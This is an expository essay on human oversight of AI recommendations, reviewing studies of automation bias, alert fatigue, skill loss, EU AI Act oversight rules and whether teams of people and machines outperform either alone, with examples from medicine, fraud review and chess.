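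*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects people from errors in AI advice. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

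The comparison group had correct advice in every case, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from the errors. A study that measured a baseline gives some evidence of harm. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline in a simulated diagnostic task.

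Experience helps reviewers, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
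|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a working system. In practice there would be fewer errors to catch, but people might also check less carefully because the system would usually be right.

Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without evidence of the bias all had experts work on tasks from their own field. Three other studies of this kind did find evidence of it, but that evidence was much weaker.

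The effort a correction takes also affects whether reviewers make it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants extracted greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports, with suggested answers already filled in. The researchers had planted four types of error that language models commonly make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A bank would create the same imbalance in effort if it let analysts confirm an alert with one click but required a written reason for overruling it. It could ask for a reason either way, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did with one group of students reviewing AI suggestions on their writing.

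Explanations, a popular remedy for automation bias, do not reliably reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A case-specific warning did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, where 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 advice that was deliberately wrong in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who were not shown these (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

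The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The physicians may also have simply followed the traffic light instead of the recommendation. Following the light would be an improvement if the three models are right more often, but it would fail on any mistake that all the models share.

### Anchoring on a displayed score

Seeing a model's score can pull a reviewer's own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. The reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model gives a payment a 30% probability of fraud, or odds of 3 to 7, partly because the customer made it at three in the morning. An analyst who then notices the hour and thinks it triples the odds of fraud will raise them to 9 to 7, or 56%. The model's estimate already included the effect of the hour, so the correct probability is still 30%.

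Training seems to help people resist a displayed score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast cancer cases in a simulation. Residents at the higher level of training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

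Hiding the score until the analyst has made a first judgement should reduce anchoring, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling when it was wrong.

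Another option is to show the evidence without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in three experiments on nutrition choices. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation, either before or after making a first choice, made better choices than people without help but learned nothing. People who saw only the explanation made better choices and also learned.

Fraud-review software could show an analyst the new device, the shared address and the customer's usual spending, without a score. This slows down easy cases, and the software still influences the analyst by selecting the evidence. An analyst who never sees the score also loses any accurate information it contains. A bank could reveal the score after the analyst's first judgement and ask for a second look if the two disagree.

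### Alert fatigue and time pressure

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that can follow when people spend their days on false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security work, defines a team as fatigued when its share of uninvestigated alerts, its false-positive rate or its loss of decision quality exceeds a set limit. The survey names low base rates as a main cause.

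People can become less vigilant when what they are looking for is rare, even if they are trying hard. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools on screens cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As people learn that there is usually nothing to find, they stop searching sooner.

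A similar decline would change the value of a fraud review. In the earlier example, reviewing a payment with a 10% probability of fraud saved $30.50 if the analyst missed 10% of frauds. If the analyst missed 30%, the review would save only $20.50, though an analyst who misses more frauds may also block fewer honest customers.

Organizations can measure this decline by planting known cases in the queue. Airport security does this with software that projects fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. If a bank plants 60 known frauds and its analysts catch 48, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 89%. At OCBC, where analysts review about 100 cases a week, planting 60 cases at five a week would take 12 weeks.

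Planted cases may also help people stay alert. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short sessions with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. But a bank can only plant kinds of fraud it already knows, so a high score on planted cases would be poor evidence that a team can spot a new scheme. Analysts may also learn to recognise the planted cases.

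Repetition may contribute more to reviewers' fatigue than the total amount of work. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, while overall workload had no clear effect. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to reject some reminders. To reduce repetition, a bank could group alerts about one account into a single case before it hires more analysts.

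A bank with too few analysts will leave some alerts unreviewed. Zeimarani and colleagues assume a median of six minutes per review and generate enough alerts to occupy five analysts full-time. With only three analysts, at least 40% of the alerts will go unreviewed, however the shifts are scheduled. The simulator sets accuracy by type of fraud, so fatigue and a full queue don't reduce it. Understaffing may therefore do more damage in practice than in the simulation.

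Studies disagree on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* proposes that the effect may depend on the task. In a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

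### Overruling the machine when it is right

Most of these remedies make people more sceptical, which can increase errors when the machine is usually right. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer who used to accept every answer now rejects a random tenth of them. On average, the reviewer corrects one error and introduces nine.

People may reject good advice because they care how relying on a machine looks to others. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested this with an image task in which participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate. One group had reason to care how others would see their use of the AI, although others' opinions could not affect their pay. That group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the other group, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%.

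When participants overruled the AI, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time, so each replacement lowered the chance of a correct answer by 60 percentage points. Overruling the AI in a further 4.5% of cases would therefore lower accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which matches the observed loss. Participants took no longer over their answers, so the loss did not come from a change in effort.

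A manager who treats frequent overruling as a sign of independent thinking could encourage the same mistake in a fraud team. It would be better to record how often analysts correct the system's errors and how often they overrule its correct answers. The team can measure both by planting some honest payments that the system has wrongly flagged and some real frauds.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on software may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for finding growths. Across 1,443 colonoscopies, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall,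 but it is worrying that the fall took only months.

The type of assistance may also matter. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) split 78 professional annotators into three equal groups to mark video so that software could anonymise it. One group worked alone, one used a "restrained" AI that made few false suggestions, and one used a "zealous" AI that missed little but made more false suggestions. The zealous AI helped annotators work faster and miss less. When all three groups then worked without AI, the annotators who had used the restrained AI did worse.

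Perhaps having to reject many suggestions kept the other annotators in practice. This seems to contradict the advice to reduce false alarms, but the videos contained plenty to find. The annotators could also judge each suggestion at a glance, whereas a fraud analyst may need half an hour to reject one alert.

One remedy for skill loss is regular practice without the software, which would also give a bank an up-to-date comparison between its analysts and its model. Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that showing evidence without a recommendation could help people learn during ordinary work too. Neither their study nor the Polish one tested whether such practice preserves skill over several years.

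### When the law requires a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, those whose intended use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

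The duty does not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Lawmakers postponed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

Even then, the duty will not apply to many fraud detection systems. Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud. Systems for detecting money laundering do not qualify for it, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that they are often outside the category anyway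 because they don't usually assess credit. There is no such exception for tools that health or life insurers use to assess risks or set prices, even if the tools also look for fraud.

Fraud detection in public benefits receives stricter treatment than in private banking. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler, who decides whether they are fraudulent. The system is high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend payments that someone needs to live on. A private bank's model that freezes a customer's account could have a similar effect but fall outside Article 14.

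Under the Commission's draft, a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk, so adding a human reviewer does not change its category. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but not simply by promising that a person will review the result.

EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and this can apply to fraud systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Regulators have said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", because a company could otherwise avoid the restriction by having someone approve every result.

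Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on design and the work setting. For example, the company that sells a fraud model does not decide how many alerts each analyst must close in a day. The trial in Pakistan also casts doubt on relying on awareness, since physicians with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice.

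### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, because people follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and do not reliably improve when they see an explanation.

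In his view, requiring a reviewer can therefore make matters worse. It gives the public and the agency a false sense of security, so a faulty system can win approval it would not get without a reviewer. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result, even if that official had little time or information. Hindi (2025) quotes Green's observation that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

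Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan before the system goes into use.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests. Experts on familiar tasks show weaker automation bias than online workers, and the traffic light trial shows that a fairly simple change can improve their judgement. A reviewer may also be the only person with the authority to restore a wrongly stopped benefit. If the law dropped the requirement for human review without replacing it, the agency could remove the reviewer to save money and keep using the faulty system.

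Another response is to design oversight assuming that individual reviewers will fail. An agency could have several people decide serious cases, limit how long anyone serves as a reviewer, and give a separate body the power to audit decisions afterwards. The AI Act applies a limited version of this to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, by requiring at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control.

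These replies give good reasons to keep reviewers in some systems, but they do not meet Green's demand for evidence in advance. The trials above found large differences between designs, so an agency can't assume its own arrangement works because another one did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that auditors can check documentation or cybersecurity against established standards, but that effective human oversight is much harder to test that way. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Regulators could ask agencies to measure the share their reviewers catch in a test with planted errors, using the staff, caseload and time limits planned for actual use.

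## Whether people and machines together beat either alone

A reviewer can catch many of a machine's errors and still make the results worse by overruling it when it is right. People with software outperform full automation only if the errors they catch outweigh the ones they introduce. Psychologists began comparing human judgement with simple formulas almost a century ago, and the formulas usually did at least as well. More recent experiments have found that people and machines together do better, on average, than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better by itself.

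### Clinicians against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of earlier offences, pointed towards success. He then compared these counts with the predictions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) say they know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

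In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared two ways of turning facts into a prediction. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them in the same way every time. Meehl counted one study in favor of the clinicians, but a later critic corrected that result. After the correction, the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinical one in every study.

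Clinicians often predicted less accurately than statistical formulas, even when they had more information. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

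In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier account of this work, Grove and Meehl found that only eight of 136 studies clearly favoured the clinicians. Those eight had no obvious feature in common, and the clinicians' experience and training made little difference to the results.

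One possible reason formulas can predict better than people is that their weights are fixed. People may give a fact more weight than past outcomes justify, and they may weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. Still, about half of the 136 studies found little difference between the two, so the main reason to use a formula is often its lower cost.

These studies mostly compare people with formulas, which leaves open how well people do when they can see the formula's answer. Grove and Meehl dismissed the suggestion that one can simply use both, because the two can disagree. If the formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant.

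### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. The researcher should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare. Each such fact is rare, but there may be enough of them to affect a fair number of cases.

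The roofers waiting in a van outside the bank branch were evidence of this kind. No payment model had a feature for them, and they were conclusive. An analyst's feeling that a customer sounded nervous on the telephone is much weaker evidence. Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg is such a good reason to overrule the formula because it is almost certain both that the leg is broken and that someone in a hip cast will stay at home. With most reasons for overruling a formula, neither the fact nor its effect is that certain.

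There is a simple argument that clinicians make too many exceptions to the formula. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall. They don't, so they must usually be wrong when they depart from it.

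Grove and Meehl admit that this argument has a gap. Many disagreements with the formula arise because the clinician weighed ordinary facts inconsistently, with no special circumstance in mind. Deliberate "broken-leg" decisions, in which the clinician overrules the formula because of such a circumstance, might be usually right but too rare to affect the totals. In that case, telling clinicians never to overrule the formula would remove their best decisions. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they advised overruling the formula only on very clear evidence.

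### Errors rescued and answers spoiled

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who sees a machine's answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the machine alone is right on 85 and the person alone is right on 75, including nine of the 15 that the machine gets wrong.

| | Person right | Person wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 66 | 19 | 85 |
| Machine wrong | 9 | 6 | 15 |
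| All | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If somebody could always tell whether to believe the person or the machine, the team would get 94 cases right. Both are wrong on the other six. The person is right on nine of the 15 cases the machine gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the person would be right on about 11 of those, and the team could get up to 96 right. People tend to make more errors on the cases the machine gets wrong, which lowers the best result any team can achieve.

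In practice, nobody can always tell when the machine is wrong. Suppose the person overrules it 15 times, correcting five errors but changing ten correct answers to wrong ones. The team then gets 85 + 5 − 10 = 80 cases right, which is five more than the person alone but five fewer than the machine alone.

The reviewer in this example insisted on their own answer in five of the nine disagreements where they were right (56%) and ten of the 19 where they were wrong (53%). These rates are nearly equal, so the reviewer could hardly distinguish good reasons for disagreeing from bad ones. Because there are 19 chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one and only nine to do the reverse, a reviewer has to be more than twice as likely to insist when right as when wrong just to match the machine. A reviewer who insisted in seven of the nine and only three of the 19 would raise the team's score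 to 89.

### The condition for complementarity

Let *A* be the machine's accuracy, *R* the share of all cases in which the team corrects an error by the machine, and *S* the share in which it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The team's accuracy is

*A* + *R* − *S*,

so the team beats the machine only if *R* > *S*. To beat the person as well, the team must correct more of the person's errors than it adds to the person's correct answers. In the example the team meets this second requirement, with nine corrections against four losses, but not the first.

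Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that the two requirements together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity, provided the team keeps every answer on which person and machine agree. If the machine is more accurate than the person, *R* > *S* is enough, because a team that beats the machine also beats the person. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a team generally can't achieve complementarity if its rule for settling disagreements uses only each party's overall accuracy. A reviewer who knows only that the machine is right 85% of the time can't tell which answers to doubt without some clue in the case itself.

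Campagner and colleagues checked the theory against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw a machine's answer, and then decided. In three studies, the team was more accurate than either the clinicians or the machine alone. The clinicians alone were more accurate than the machine in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. In one of the three, endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions were right 77% of the time alone, the machine 73% and the team 80%. When the endoscopists disagreed with the machine and kept their own answer, they were right in 954 cases and wrong in 251. In a study of heart traces, the doctors alone were right 59% of the time, the machine 70% and the team 66%. When these doctors disagreed with the machine and kept their own answer, they were right in 71 cases and wrong in 102.

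Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that doctors in the second pattern deferred too little to the machine, although the paper calls this pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. In the study of heart traces, doctors rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (12 cases). Far more often, they kept a wrong answer after seeing the machine's correct one. The same was true in the other three studies without complementarity. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's may have made the doctors more stubborn.

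Counting errors equally is also wrong for fraud. Suppose a missed fraud costs $500 and a wrongful block costs $50, as before, and a reviewer releases 20 blocked payments, 17 of which are legitimate. Accuracy improves because the reviewer corrects 17 errors and makes three new ones, but the company saves $850 and loses $1,500. At these costs, blocking a payment saves money on average if the chance of fraud exceeds about 9%. A reviewer who blocks payments that the machine accepted therefore still saves the company money if only one in five is fraudulent.

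### The average of 106 experiments

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people, machines and teams of the two on the same tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The review expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A positive *g* means the team did better.

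| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

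If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen result from a team beats one from a person alone about 67% of the time. A *g* of −0.23 means that it beats one from the person or machine alone, whichever is stronger, about 44% of the time. The average loss is therefore real but small, and it may be slightly exaggerated because the one that scored higher was sometimes just luckier.

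Fraud review is a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Decision tasks made up about 85% of the results, and on average teams of people and machines lost accuracy on them. The teams showed a gain on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Drafting a suspicious transaction report is closer to a creation task.

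The relative strength of person and machine mattered most. Teams did better than either alone when the person was stronger, as in the bird classification task described earlier. When the machine was stronger, as with the fake hotel reviews, teams did worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which would raise *R* and lower *S*.

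Explanations and displays of the machine's confidence, which researchers often study, made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but that is far too few experiments to rely on. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so a bank can't use the average to predict the effect of its own design.

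### Experiments with newer models

The review's studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, which gave some reason to think that teams were improving. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis, has since found that teams again did worse than whichever of the person or machine did better alone, with an average *g* of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Teams again did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. The analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and hardly any in the earlier review.

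AI agents did nearly all the work of this analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and will add new studies as they appear. In a small check of 30 papers, an agent built on a different company's model found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were also small. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrank the loss to −0.20, but it remained statistically significant.

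Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI working alone. The other experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably out of date by October 2026. They also left out simple classifiers, the type of program that produces most fraud scores.

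Teams of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the work. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Individual experiments show that people can add little to a strong model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes one by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human forecaster's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone. The predictions were combined only after both sets had been made, so the forecaster could not question the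 model's reasons.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much accuracy could improve by choosing between people's answers and a model's. They gave questions on several subjects to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 77.8%. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone and far too few to rule out chance.

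People could correct only 29% of the model's errors in that study, against 60% in the invented example. The larger problem was finding those errors, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reported a similar result with other models. On one set of 717 questions, Anthropic's Sonnet model alone was right 53.4% of the time, and the best combination with people was no better. Perfectly choosing between the model's answer and people's answer on each question would have reached 70.4%.

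Both studies used people without special expertise, and experts might have corrected more errors. But the gap between the best possible result and the actual one is large enough to matter for experts too, and even excellent analysts add nothing if the software sends them the wrong cases.

### How much a laboratory task resembles fraud review

Most of these experiments leave out an analyst's main advantage, the ability to gather more evidence. Participants usually see the same text or picture as the machine and have to decide immediately. They can't call the cardholder, look up a linked account or wait a day for more information. This removes nearly all of what Meehl called broken legs, decisive facts that the model doesn't have. The result of −0.27 for decision tasks is therefore better evidence about an analyst who rereads the model's inputs than about one who investigates.

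Participants in experiments also typically judge a sample of all cases, while a fraud analyst gets the payments that are hardest to classify. On those payments, the analyst may be the stronger party in Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison, even if the model is far more accurate overall. A bank should therefore compare analysts and the model on the payments its analysts actually review.

Other differences make laboratory results look too favourable. Participants in a one-hour experiment aren't worn down by months of false alarms or targeted by thieves who study their habits. Fraud is rare, but experimenters often use balanced samples so that they need fewer cases. Participants also have little to lose. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so their results, whether good or bad, may not apply to professionals.

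### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two studies avoided several of these problems by testing professional fraud analysts on real payments. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, and one of its customers, an online retailer. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

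The retailer's model scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. Its system automatically approved payments below 500 and rejected those above 617, and analysts reviewed the rest. In both experiments, the analysts first reviewed payments with only the usual details, such as addresses, items and customer history. They then reviewed other payments with the model's score added. Finally, they also saw an explanation, which listed the six features that had moved the score most and coloured them green or red. Each experiment tried three common methods of producing these lists.

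| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 | 9.7–11.6% |

Analysts worked faster with the score in both studies, but its effect on accuracy differed. In the 2021 study, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when analysts were shown the score (*p* = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues counted this as significant, though the usual threshold is 0.05. In the 2022 study, accuracy rose by almost six points (*p* = 0.03).

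The results differ partly because the samples contained different shares of fraud. Jesus and colleagues selected a sample that was half fraudulent, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual share in the review band, 15%. The analysts approved most payments in both experiments, which leads to many errors when half of the payments are fraudulent. With 15% fraud and the analysts' 2021 error rates, their accuracy would have been 77% with payment details alone, almost exactly the 2022 figure, and 72% with the score, far below the 82% in 2022. The different mix therefore explains the overall level of accuracy but not the opposite effects of the score. With three analysts and a few hundred payments, chance may explain much of the rest.

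Amarasinghe and colleagues' last measure shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. They estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud as three times the payment's value and a refused honest customer as 0.8 times. The score reduced this loss only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which could easily be chance. With the score, the analysts refused fewer honest customers but caught no more fraud, and missed fraud was the more expensive mistake.

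Most of the gain in speed seems to come from analysts passing fewer doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They passed on 2.2% of payments with the score, compared with 5.9% without it. The researchers added ten minutes for each payment passed on, so this difference alone would save about 22 of the 28 seconds gained per payment. The score seems to have made analysts more willing to decide for themselves. It is harder to say whether it should have, because the researchers assumed that the senior colleague was always right.

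The explanations slowed analysts down without improving their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed them explanations made of randomly chosen features or useless ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's network address. The analysts did about as well with these as with the genuine explanations. They felt surer of their decisions with genuine explanations than with the score alone, but their results were not visibly better. In interviews, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to the company's past decisions. A language model that searches the records could supply this, which may be one reason explanations look more useful in the newer experiments.

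Neither study reports how the model would have done alone on the same payments, so it's unclear whether the analysts and the model together did better than either alone. A rough comparison is possible for 2022. Approving every payment in the band would have been 85% accurate, because 85% of the payments were honest. That is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition, but it would have let through all the fraud. With the study's cost weights, and assuming that honest and fraudulent payments were equally large on average, approving everything would have lost about 13% of revenue and refusing everything 20%. The analysts lost about 9%, so they saved the retailer money, before counting their wages. A well-chosen threshold inside the band might have done as well at almost no cost, and the study could have checked this by reporting one more line of results.

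The order of the stages is another weakness. All three analysts saw payment details first, then scores, then explanations, so practice or boredom could have caused some of the changes. With a larger team, the researchers could have assigned the conditions at random.

### Freestyle chess

The best-known story of people and machines winning together comes from chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion. A year later, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and he thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

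In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with their own computers. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, also competed but did worse than strong players with ordinary laptops. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateur club players with three computers, won the tournament despite being far weaker at chess than the grandmasters they beat.

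Kasparov concluded from this in a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The amateurs' skill was getting their computers to examine the right positions in depth. They knew when to doubt an engine's first answer and how to check it, so they could rescue its errors without spoiling many good moves.

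One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, since a knockout final lasts only a few games. But teams of people and computers kept doing well for some years. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, such teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42. These totals don't account for the number of entrants of each kind or the strength of their hardware, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

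Meanwhile, chess engines kept improving. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero had started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. A person who overruled a program that strong during a game would nearly always be making a mistake.

The change comes from the balance of rescued and spoiled answers. Suppose the machine in the earlier example improves from 85 correct answers to 97, and the person is right on one of the remaining three errors. The team can now get at most 98 right. If the person still overrules the machine 15 times, at least 14 of those decisions must be wrong, and the team drops to 84. The person is no worse at the task, but the same habit of overruling the machine now does serious rather than moderate harm.

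In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. They still choose openings, compare engines and decide which lines to analyse for longer. At the highest level almost every game is now a draw, which makes any human contribution hard to see. Engines that play nearly perfectly would also draw with each other, so the draws alone don't prove that people add nothing.

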